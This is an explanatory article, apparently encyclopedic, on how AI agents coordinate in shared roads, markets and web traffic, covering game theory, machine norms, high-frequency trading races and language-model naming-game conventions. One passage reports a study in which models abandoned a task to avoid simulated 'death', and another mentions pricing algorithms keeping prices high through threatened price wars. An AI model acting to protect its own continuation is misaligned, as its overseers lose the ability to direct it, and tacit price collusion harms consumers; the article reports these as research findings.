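# Coordination among AI agents when humans are removed from shared environments

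## Shared spaces where machines mostly meet machines

Coordination among AI agents means that machines working for different owners fit their actions together when they use the same road, market or network. In computing, "agent" is a broad term. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies it to any active piece of software with a function to perform, from a heating controller to the system that drives a car, and to people and organisations as well. The subject draws on economics, traffic engineering and computer networking. It has become practical because machines now do much of the trading and browsing, and some of the driving, that people used to do. Roads and markets have rulebooks, but these were never complete, and people on the spot filled the gaps, mostly without noticing.

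A *shared environment* is a space or resource that several independently controlled agents use at once, such as a street, a network link or an order book (an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell). A warehouse where one company's computer routes every robot doesn't qualify, however crowded it is, because a single planner can settle each conflict before it happens. A public road has no such planner. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most existing methods assume somebody designs the coordination in advance, which is impractical when the designers work apart. Its examples are cars from several manufacturers on the same streets, and energy systems that utilities and households install separately on the same grid. This diagnosis holds even though the paper's remedy, agents that revise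 their own goals in response to one another, is a proposal and not yet a tested system.

The *machine share* is the fraction of participants in a shared environment that machines operate. *Mixed autonomy* means that human-operated and machine-operated participants use the same space, so the machine share is above zero and below one.

### How large the machine share is

Stock and futures markets were early to automate. On the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), algorithms accounted for 57% of trades in shares in April 2025, up from 54% over the previous financial year and less than half two years earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*. Shares were the last segment there that algorithms came to dominate; they had dominated derivatives for most of a decade, according to an editorial in Business Standard. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse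 June 2026* (2026) puts trading through servers housed at the exchange at a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026. That figure excludes algorithms running elsewhere, so the full machine share is presumably higher. American futures markets were more automated years earlier. In 2019, Gizmodo reported on a study of eight of these markets by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator. Machines made at least 70% of the trades in all but one, livestock.

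By most counts, machines are now the majority on the web. Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The company put the bots' share at 57.5% in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still had it above half. The security firm Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of 53% of web traffic for 2025, up from 51% the year before.

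These firms see different parts of the web and count different things, and both sell tools for managing bots. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* counts only requests for HTML pages, which leaves out the images and scripts that a browser fetches along with a page. Osmonbekov explains that detection systems catch bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, but miss agents that browse like people and mistake some real visitors for bots. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the company's data "a bit messy", and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that plain bots such as search crawlers probably overtook people more than a decade ago. The exact percentages and the date of the crossover therefore deserve little weight, but it seems safe to say that machines account for around half of the traffic or more. Most AI-driven traffic still comes from crawlers gathering training material,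 and the rest, a small but very fast-growing share, comes from agents that click links and fill in forms.

Streets are far from having mostly machine traffic. In Austin, Texas, where several companies run robotaxis and some of these cars have already ended up in a standoff, people still drive nearly all the vehicles on the road. Suppose a city has 500,000 ordinary cars and 1,000 robotaxis, and each robotaxi covers ten times the distance of a private car because it is out all day. Robotaxis then make up 0.2% of vehicles but about 2% of distance driven. Distance is the better measure because parked cars don't encounter other traffic.

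If participants meet at random and the machine share is *m*, a machine's next encounter is with another machine with probability *m*, and a fraction *m*² of all encounters are between two machines. That fraction is one in 2,500 when the machine share is 2%, and about a third when it is 57%. Encounters between machines become the majority only when the machine share passes 71%, a level that most of those American futures markets had reached or come close to by 2019. Real meetings are not random. Robotaxis cluster at depots, chargers and busy kerbs, so they meet one another much more often than the formula predicts, and problems can start while their city-wide share is still tiny.

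### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what others choose. Three simple games describe much of what happens when agents share a space.

In a *matching* game, everyone gains by making the same choice, and it hardly matters which one. For example, driving on either side of the road works, provided that all the drivers pick the same side.

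In a *giving-way* game, which textbooks call chicken, two agents gain when one goes and the other waits, but each would rather be the one that goes.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is worse, because each agent does better by taking more whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off when both take more. Crawlers on a small website can face something close to this. Suppose two operators get a value of 3 each if both fetch pages sparingly, but only 1 each if both are greedy, because they slow the site down. If only one is greedy, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each operator gains one point by being greedy whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Weiss and colleagues describe a similar problem on the real web, where indiscriminate crawling wastes AI companies' computing power and loads publishers' servers. In 2025 Cloudflare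 responded by blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains, whether or not their operators crawled carefully.

A remedy for one of these games may not work in another. A shared habit is enough when agents need to match each other's choices, but when one has to give way, they need something that distinguishes the two sides. Neither helps in the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is unreliable because whoever makes it gains by breaking it, so the payoffs have to change.

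### Two cars on a one-lane street

In one example of giving way, two cars meet from opposite directions where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. Each can go or wait, and the table shows one car's payoffs.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | −10 | 2 |
| **This car waits** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that the cars are identical, cannot communicate, and choose at random with some fixed probability. Let *p* be the probability that the other car goes. Going then pays −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 12*p*, on average. Waiting pays 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. If either option paid more, a car would do best to take it every time, so randomising makes sense only where the two are equal:

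2 − 12*p* = *p*, and therefore *p* = 2/13, or about 15%.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither car can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the outcome is poor. Both cars wait with probability (11/13)², or in about 72% of rounds. In 26%, one car passes while the other waits, and in the remaining 2% they collide. Of the rounds in which either car moves, one in twelve ends in a crash. The average payoff to each car is 2/13, or 0.15, whereas an orderly passage would give one of them 2 and the other 1.

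Making the cars more cautious, and changing nothing else, reduces crashes but leaves both cars stationary more often. If the penalty for a collision is 100 instead of 10, the same algebra gives *p* = 2/103. The cars then crash in only about one round in 2,650, but neither car moves in 96% of rounds.

The outcome is worse if the cars' choices involve no chance. Darius and colleagues distinguish probabilistic agents from deterministic ones, whose output follows strictly from their input. Two cars running the same deterministic program on the same input do the same thing, so they either crash or wait indefinitely. Waiting indefinitely is a case of *deadlock*, a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. An engineer who tested either car alone would not find a fault.

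If the cars have human drivers, one can wave the other through. The wave doesn't change the payoffs or commit either driver to anything, but it solves the problem. If the driver who is waved through expects the other to wait, they would get 2 by going and 0 by waiting. The driver who waved would get 1 by waiting and −10 by going, if they expect the other to go. Neither gains by acting against the message, so both can believe it. The average payoff rises from 0.15 to 1.5.

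When two drivers each wait for the other to go, a wave settles the matter only if one driver waves and the other doesn't. Anything that makes identical agents in identical positions act differently is *symmetry breaking*, and chance, rank or a message can do it. If both drivers wave at once, they are still stuck, but people differ in temper and hurry, so one of them soon goes. Two copies of one program could keep signaling in unison indefinitely, so fitting a car with a signal lamp doesn't by itself replace a driver's wave.

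### What people supply without being asked

Gestures are the most visible thing people bring to a shared space. People wave, nod and flash their headlights, and drivers edge forward a foot to show they mean to go. These gestures settle who goes first when the rules don't cover the situation or nobody remembers them.

People also bend rules. A driver stuck behind a broken-down van crosses the solid line when the road is clear, and one who meets another car on the narrow street may put two wheels on the pavement, an option that the table above doesn't even contain. Every rulebook has situations in which no permitted move gets anyone out. A system that follows the rules strictly stops there, and whatever is behind it stops as well. Human drivers treat the rule as having a purpose, and usually get moving again. (Sometimes they misjudge it, and that is one reason for having the rule.)

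Disapproval changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because a horn, a glare or a complaint to the manager penalises selfish behaviour. In the crawler example, greed scored one point more than restraint whatever the other side did, so any penalty above one point makes restraint the better choice in both cases. In Li and colleagues' version for machines, the agent pursues *J* − *αH*, where *J* is its original goal, *H* measures how much it hoards, and *α* sets the size of the penalty. People on a street penalise hoarding without anyone having set *α*, but among machines somebody has to build the part that detects hoarding and the part that penalises it.

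Although slowness makes people worse at most tasks, it is useful in a shared space because it limits how fast they can react to each other's reactions. A trader who needs several seconds to read a price and respond gets through a handful of exchanges in a minute, which leaves time for news to arrive, for someone to have doubts, or for a supervisor to call. Programs that respond in thousandths of a second can go through many thousands of rounds in the same minute with nothing from outside to interrupt them.

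Finally, different people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 cars pass an unusual junction each day, and each driver has a 1% chance of misreading it and stopping dead. With 100 different people driving, about one car stops each day and the rest steer round it. If all 100 cars have the same software and the same view of the junction, none of them stops on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day they all stop and no traffic is left to flow round the obstruction. Both cases average one mistake a day, so a safety record that reports only averages would show no difference.

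People drive drunk or distracted and trade greedily often enough that a machine may well outperform them on every measure that looks at one vehicle or one account at a time. Those measures don't capture the five contributions, which people make to the group as a whole.

### Three ways for people to be absent

Discussions of "removing humans" run together three different conditions, and an environment can meet any one of them without the others.

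*No human at the controls* means that software chooses the individual actions. Automated trading as NSE defines it fits this description because software generates orders and sends them to the exchange once specified conditions hold, with no manual entry. Many people still trade in that market alongside the programs, and others supervise it.

*No human in the space* means that no person is physically present among the participants. A fenced-off container yard can meet this definition even if remote operators steer every vehicle by joystick. A robotaxi on a city street does not meet it, even though nobody is in the driver's seat, because passengers, pedestrians and human drivers are present and can wave, shout or move a traffic cone.

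*No human supervising* means that nobody who could step in is watching. Most robotaxi services do not meet this condition, since they keep remote staff whom the vehicle can ask what to do. Darius and colleagues even count recognizing when it must hand control to a human among an intelligent agent's abilities. A crawler that someone scheduled months ago and forgot has nobody to hand control to.

The effects of removing people depend on which roles they leave. When people stop operating the machines, their slow reactions and varied mistakes disappear, even if many pedestrians remain. Disapproval and most gestures last as long as there are people in the space, although a glare has little effect on a driverless car. Rule-bending can survive under remote supervision, provided that the supervisor has the authority to allow it and hears of the problem in time. On the one-lane street, a remote operator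 can check the camera feed and tell one car to reverse, which achieves the same result as the wave, perhaps a minute later. In a market where programs trade thousands of times a minute, the same delay leaves the supervisor able to do little except stop the trading and assess the losses.

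## What counts as a norm among machines

A *norm* is a regularity in behaviour that persists because of how members of a group react to those who follow or break it. People on a street, for example, penalise selfish driving with a horn or a glare, which works because other drivers mind it. Suppose that every robotaxi in a city stops two metres behind the vehicle in front. The cars might do so because other cars penalise them for coming closer, or because every company's engineers happened to pick the same safe distance. Watching the cars doesn't show which explanation is right. But if one company changes its cars' stopping distance, other cars will penalise them only if the distance is a norm.

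*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a definition of a norm that applies to people, animals and software. Under this definition, a norm is a regularity in a group's behaviour that the agents maintain by affecting one another's stakes. A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. The regularity must also be one of several that could have arisen in similar conditions, since norms tend to be arbitrary. The paper cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Nearly all the contracts in any one village divided the crop in the same way, but another village with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes might divide it differently.

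### Three tests

The definition leads to a procedure that a researcher can run on any group of agents:

1. *Regularity.* Measure whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike. If it doesn't, there is no regularity to explain.
2. *Social maintenance.* Remove the means by which the agents reward or punish one another. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it survives, look into its history, because a habit that the same community once enforced still counts. A regularity that the community never enforced is either *environmental scaffolding*, meaning that the surroundings produce it (animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only water hole), or an *emulated regularity*, which the agents took over from some other community that did enforce it.
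3. *Multiple equilibria.* Run the system many times from similar starting conditions. If different runs settle on different behaviour, the regularity is a norm. If every run ends in the same place, it is *social scaffolding*: the agents do keep the pattern up between them, but the structure of their interaction allows only one result.

An engineer could run the maintenance test on the robotaxis by putting them in a simulator where no car brakes, honks or changes lane in response to another, and checking whether they still leave two metres. Cars that learned from recordings of human driving probably would, and their spacing would then be an emulated regularity. Human drivers kept their distance partly because other people objected to tailgating, and the software would have copied the habit even though no robotaxi had ever reacted to another's tailgating.

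Earlier researchers studying software agents usually considered a behaviour a norm once a fixed share of the population had adopted it, with thresholds ranging from 35% to 100%. They also programmed how the behaviour spread. This is reasonable when the experimenter has written the agents, but nobody specified how a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) should respond to its neighbours.

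The tests are easy to run in a laboratory but hard to run on a city, because nobody can restart a city. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of real systems with the channels between agents cut. But a replay soon departs from the log, and from then on somebody has to work out what each agent would have done. This is at least possible with software agents, provided that every owner hands over a working copy.

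Some machine behaviour meets all three conditions. One example is algorithms that learn to keep prices high by answering a rival's price cut with a price war. The shared names that language models settle on in naming games also meet the conditions, but more weakly.

### The race for speed in trading

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is a harder case. The firms plainly influence one another and end up behaving alike. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces their behaviour to a detail of how exchanges work.

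Most exchanges run a continuous market, accepting orders at any instant and processing them one at a time. A market maker, a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell, posts its prices there. Suppose that futures on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, jump in Chicago. A fund in New York that tracks the same index is now worth more than the market maker's posted selling price. The market maker sends a cancellation, and at the same moment every other fast firm sends an order to buy at the old price. Only the first message to arrive counts. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them posted the offer, it loses nine races out of ten. All ten saw the same public news, so the winner did not outsmart the others. The market maker covers the expected loss by widening its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race when they trade.

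A firm's speed matters only relative to its rivals' speed. Suppose that two firms share a yearly profit of 10 from such trades, and that a faster line costs 3 a year. If neither buys it, they get 5 each. If one does, it takes all the trades and keeps 7, while the other gets nothing. If both do, they split the trades again and keep 2 each. Buying pays better whatever the other firm does (7 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 0), so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and it repeats whenever someone offers a faster line.

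The firms can hardly send messages between Chicago and New York any faster. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds. Light needs roughly 4 milliseconds each way, so perhaps half a millisecond was left to gain. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2012) found in trading records that the one-way delay fell by 3 milliseconds between April 2010 and August 2012. Despite all this spending, the profit available each time the futures and the fund fell out of line hardly changed between 2005 and 2011, though the typical time they stayed out of line shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7.

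The race passes the regularity test, at least among the firms that take part, because their speeds converge on the fastest available. It also passes the maintenance test, since a firm without rivals would have no reason to pay for the cable. It fails the multiple equilibria test because every continuous market develops a race towards the fastest speed the technology allows, and Anagnou and Salge know of none that settled on a slow one. They therefore class the race as social scaffolding.

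Their claim that no firm can punish another for being fast seems too strong. In the example with two firms, both could agree to do without the faster line and threaten to buy it if the other did. A cheat would gain 2 in the first year (7 instead of 5) and lose 3 in every year after that (2 instead of 5), so the threat might well deter cheating. Real firms face two obstacles that the example leaves out. Spending on speed is private information, as Capponi and Zhu (2025) point out in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, so rivals may learn of a new link only when they start losing. Newcomers who never agreed to anything can also enter. The classification still holds, however, because the multiple-equilibria test excludes stable outcomes that no market ever reaches.

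The race is hard to measure from public data because an order that arrives too late never changes the list of standing offers, so the exchange's feed doesn't show it. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages, including failed ones, that the London Stock Exchange handled for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. There were an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest shares, or about one a minute. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. A typical race was worth only around £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in those shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at stake in the world's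 stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

Studies from 2026 have had to infer races from public feeds, with similar results. On one exchange, the gaps between consecutive orders cluster around 29 millionths of a second. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) explains this as the time a message takes to leave the exchange and return, with almost no time added for the trader's program to decide. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds separate transactions a few millionths of a second apart on the Chicago futures exchange CME, and treats races as the leading explanation, although the exchange's own pacing of orders could also produce them. Cryptocurrency trading has also sped up. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the two steps of a common arbitrage trade on the exchange Binance, and found that most of the volume moved from delays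 of 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per trade fell there, unlike in the earlier American data.

### Trading in batches

A group with a norm might move to a different one and stay there. Trading firms have no slower custom to move to, so ending their race for speed requires changing the market's rules. Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at once at a single price.

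A firm that is 5 millionths of a second ahead now benefits only if the news breaks in the last 5 millionths of a second before the batch closes, which is about one time in 20,000. Otherwise the market maker has time to withdraw its old offer. If it doesn't, the firms that saw the news have to outbid one another for it, which drives the price up to what the share is now worth. The batch interval must be long compared with the differences in speed. A lead of 3 milliseconds would still matter in 3% of batches lasting a tenth of a second and in every batch lasting one millisecond.

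Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. No large exchange has switched from continuous trading to batches in a way that would test this, but the Taiwan Stock Exchange did the opposite on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares its 100 largest stocks with Korean ones. After the switch, market makers lost more to traders who hit their outdated prices, and the overall cost of trading rose, as the theory predicts. The increase was in the busiest stocks, while other savings offset the losses in quieter ones. Prices didn't become clearly more accurate.

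Citadel Securities, a large market maker with a commercial interest in the question, took the same switch as proof that continuous trading is better. Its *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the volume on offer at posted prices more than doubled and spreads narrowed. The two accounts of costs are hard to reconcile. The comparison with Korea deserves more weight because the switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when markets everywhere were in turmoil, and Korea went through the same shock.

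A more basic objection is that market makers face risks besides speed. They also lose money to investors with private information, and batching doesn't remove that advantage. In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model (*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, 2022), how much each of these risks matters depends on the auction's design. The best interval is also uncertain. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that shorter rounds expose a market maker for less time per round but make the venue worth attacking more often.

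Exchanges have their own reasons to keep the current design. They sell fast connections, and Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that this income helps keep an inefficient design in place. Exchanges also earn fees on volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch.

One reform gives the platform a share of the money. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions in bulk before recording them on the Ethereum blockchain. Arrival times there are partly random, so traders raced by sending many copies of the same transaction and paying a fee for each copy that failed. Arbitrum then began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. Capponi and Zhu found that duplicates fell and the platform's revenue rose relative to similar networks, although traders without the head start failed more often. Firms still compete just as hard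 for priority, but now by bidding.

### Minds and stakes

Some researchers would say that a market of programs has no norms. One school holds that norms require an intrinsic motivation to follow and enforce them, and another that they require shared intentionality, the capacity to act together as a "we". On either view, a price war between algorithms is only deterrence, because no algorithm regards undercutting as wrong.

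Anagnou and Salge answer that such definitions can find norms only where machine psychology overlaps with ours, and the overlap may be tiny. Biologists had the same trouble with animals. They argue that it is better to first establish that a group has a norm and then look for whatever produces it. This seems right for predicting what a street or market full of machines will do, even though it counts as norms some cases that most people would call deterrence. But the psychological view draws attention to how long a norm lasts. Someone who has internalised a norm often follows it when nobody is looking and extends it to unforeseen situations, whereas an agent that responds only to penalties will stop following it when the penalties end.

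Penalties also require an agent to have something at stake. A trading program has a stake in profit because its programmer gave it one. A language model doesn't eat or age, and Anagnou and Salge hold that it has no stake in continuing to exist. It can still act as if something mattered to it. Sometimes an experimenter gives it a stake in the prompt, for example by telling it to maximise its points. At other times the stake comes from training on human text, in which case nobody chose it and researchers discover it afterwards.

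In 2025, for example, Zhu and colleagues showed models a list of made-up participants who all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly on its own. The models often went along. This looks like a trace of the human wish to fit in, but it isn't a norm by the behavioural definition, because the made-up participants can't react to anyone. Bito and colleagues (2026) had models vote on questions with no correct answer, and five of the six models conformed more when others would see or judge the vote. If that holds in groups of real agents, they would have a way to punish one another. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) reported that models abandoned a task when it meant crossing a zone that would "kill" them in a simulation. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as a sign that models have something like survival at stake, but consider the evidence weaker.

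A norm can exist whether such a stake is genuine or imitated, provided that other agents can affect it and that behaviour changes as a result. Whether behaviour has changed is easy to misjudge with language models, because an agent that has been told off may apologise, promise to do better and carry on as before. Similarly, if honking at a robotaxi never changes how it drives, either on the spot or after an update, the honking doesn't enforce anything.

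### Turn-taking in assisted cars

Machines can disturb the norms between people well before they have norms of their own. For *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person used an onboard camera to steer a small robotic car remotely along a single road towards their partner's car. Someone had to give way by leaving the road, which cut that car's speed by 75%. The faster a player reached the far end, the more of a $1.50 bonus they earned. Each pair played ten rounds, so the players could split the loss by taking turns giving way.

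Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once when they came close to an obstacle. Others had automatic steering, which swerved them off the road at the last moment. In the main experiment, half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
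|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With automatic steering, turn-taking disappeared. Players without messages held their course 97% of the time until the warning sounded, and the share of rounds in which one gave way to the other fell from 34.6% to 4.7%. The payoffs explain much of this. Two stubborn drivers no longer crashed, so going straight was never worse than giving way, and the giving-way game had become a prisoner's dilemma. The steering system was in effect an accidental maintenance test, because it removed the threat of a collision, which each driver could use to penalize the other's stubbornness.

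Payoffs may not fully explain the players' behavior. When cars had both systems, holding course took more time than giving way, and taking turns would again have given the highest payoff, yet players seldom did it even when they could send messages. With 15 pairs in each condition, however, the 5.3% figure represents only 8 of 150 rounds, which could all have come from a single pair.

In another 15 pairs, the automatic steering stopped working after the fifth round, and the players knew it. They kept driving much as before. Shirado and colleagues conclude that reciprocity may take time and effort to rebuild. Five rounds is a short time to look for a recovery, so this shows little more than that the habit didn't return at once.

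Among players who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round despite the loss of turn-taking, against 56 cents for those without any assistance. But they lost a way of dealing with each other that might have been useful elsewhere. The effect of assistance also depended on which part of the driving the machine took over. Automatic braking left the decision to the driver and gave both sides more time. In pairs without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%.

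The experiment simplifies mixed autonomy. Players met the same partner ten times, whereas drivers on a busy road mostly meet strangers. Both cars in a pair also always had the same equipment, but during a real transition a driver without automatic steering will often face one who has it.

The experiment by Shirado and colleagues provides very little evidence about spaces without people, because a human made every choice except the last-moment stop or swerve. They remark that fully automated vehicles in contact with one another could be centrally controlled, essentially as one agent. That may be true of one company's fleet, but rival companies' cars on a public road have no common controller, and whether they would develop their own norms is a separate question. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that AI agents in a shared space that nobody administered invented conventions for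 naming themselves and claiming shared resources, but leaves open whether the agents enforced these as norms.

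## Choosing the same thing and choosing different things

A convention can last without anyone enforcing it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as the others do, where another regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. A driver who moved to the right alone would be in danger, so people would keep left even without punishment. A norm, by contrast, depends on how others react when someone breaks it.

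Lewis's definition explains why a convention lasts, but strangers who don't yet have one need another way to pick the same option. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often do this by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone involved. Two people who win a prize if both write "heads" or both write "tails" mostly write "heads". The payoffs don't favor either word, so a theory that looks only at payoffs predicts that they will match half the time. They do better because they share a language and a culture, and can guess what the other will think of first. Language models trained on much the same text share many such cues.

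### Agreeing on a name with nobody in charge

When nothing stands out, a group can still reach a convention by trial and error. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game in repeated random pairs. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from the same list of ten, which each saw in its own random order. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and otherwise each lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, so no agent had a reason to aim for group-wide agreement.

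The groups still settled on one letter, though several were about equally popular at first. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by about the 15th round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 converged in about the same number of rounds, and groups that chose from all 26 letters also converged.

The mechanism is easier to see in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched in its first encounter repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that didn't match switched letters 97.3% of the time. If both agents in a mismatched pair switch, they swap letters, and the group's totals of Q and M stay the same. The totals change only when one of them keeps its letter, and these agents kept M more often. An agent that had matched on M and then met an agent that chose Q kept M 16% of the time, while one that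 had matched on Q and then met an agent that chose M kept Q 6% of the time.

This small asymmetry determined which option the groups settled on. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet all 40 groups ended up on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. A safety test run on one fresh copy of a model at a time would miss it.

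Agents can reach consensus without being rewarded for agreeing. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) found this with copies of GPT-4o that had to name an object "cat" or "dog". According to Tanaka, an agent evenly split between the two words still has to say one of them, and the listener treats that word as evidence and leans towards it. If agents could transmit the even split itself, a group that started evenly split would stay that way. The winning word varied from run to run in groups of 8, but in groups of 800 a weak preference for "cat" consistently decided the outcome. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement by chance alone grows in proportion to group size, so in a large group there is time for even a slight preference to determine the result.

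### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added a *committed minority* of agents that always used the other letter. The table shows the smallest number of these agents that converted the rest of the group.

| Model | First pick is M (no memory) | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
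|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Here it ranged from zero to 67%. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, so Q was never a convention for them by Lewis's definition, because they didn't prefer to follow it even when everyone else did. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on Q, one committed agent was enough to change the group's choice, so one hacked or badly configured machine could do the same. For Claude, the evidence of collective bias on this pair of letters is weak. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve, and both letters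 were equally hard to dislodge. Each threshold also rests on only three to ten runs.

These models are now old, but later work has extended the results. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested groups of up to 10,000 agents and found that, as groups grow, the critical share settles at a value that a simple mathematical model predicts. Operators might therefore be able to estimate how fragile a convention is before relying on it. Real shared environments also contain models from several companies. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), mixed groups playing the naming game converged on the view of their strongest member. However, the agents exchanged only single labels, and any agent could meet any other.

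### Discovery or recall

Language models are trained on text about coordination games, so they may be repeating what they learned. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code drops all other letters from an agent's list of candidates after a match, which by itself makes further matches on the same letter more likely.

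*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that the models had recognised a different game. Every model the experimenters asked took the prompt to describe a single partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice for that game would keep the first letter that succeeded, so different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The advice would also have protected an established letter against a committed minority. The code drops unmatched letters, but this is a standard part of the naming game and treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q.

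The reply is convincing about collective bias and tipping points, but less so about agreement itself, which much simpler programs also reach under these rules. The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people. On a road or in a market, a convention that machines reach because their training text describes conventions works as well as any other, provided that it also works with unfamiliar partners.

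### Partners that learned apart

Agents in a naming game meet repeatedly, but two cars from different companies may meet only once, at a junction. Researchers call working with a stranger at the first attempt *zero-shot coordination*. It is hard for systems that learn by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two copies that come to treat the hint "blue" as an instruction to play the leftmost card. They do very well together, but an agent from another training run will misread the hint because it hasn't learned their code.

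Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and tested it on a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers arbitrarily, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Other-Play shuffles the interchangeable levers for one of the players during training. A habit such as "pull the third lever" then stops working, and the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, which they can both identify reliably. In Hanabi the method shuffles the colours, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that the resulting agents tend to give hints about a card's number rather than its colour.

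Other-Play requires a designer to specify in advance which features are interchangeable, which is difficult on a street. It also doesn't help when every option is interchangeable. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, agents that ignored the labels would match one time in ten at best.

Language models can use labels, but they don't always agree on what the labels imply. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested them on a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. If the players have no shared code, guessing from the light earns nothing on average, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5 points. In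 one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light, reasoning that "on" usually goes with "cat". Its partner, GPT-5.2, wrote that the natural convention was "light on = dog".

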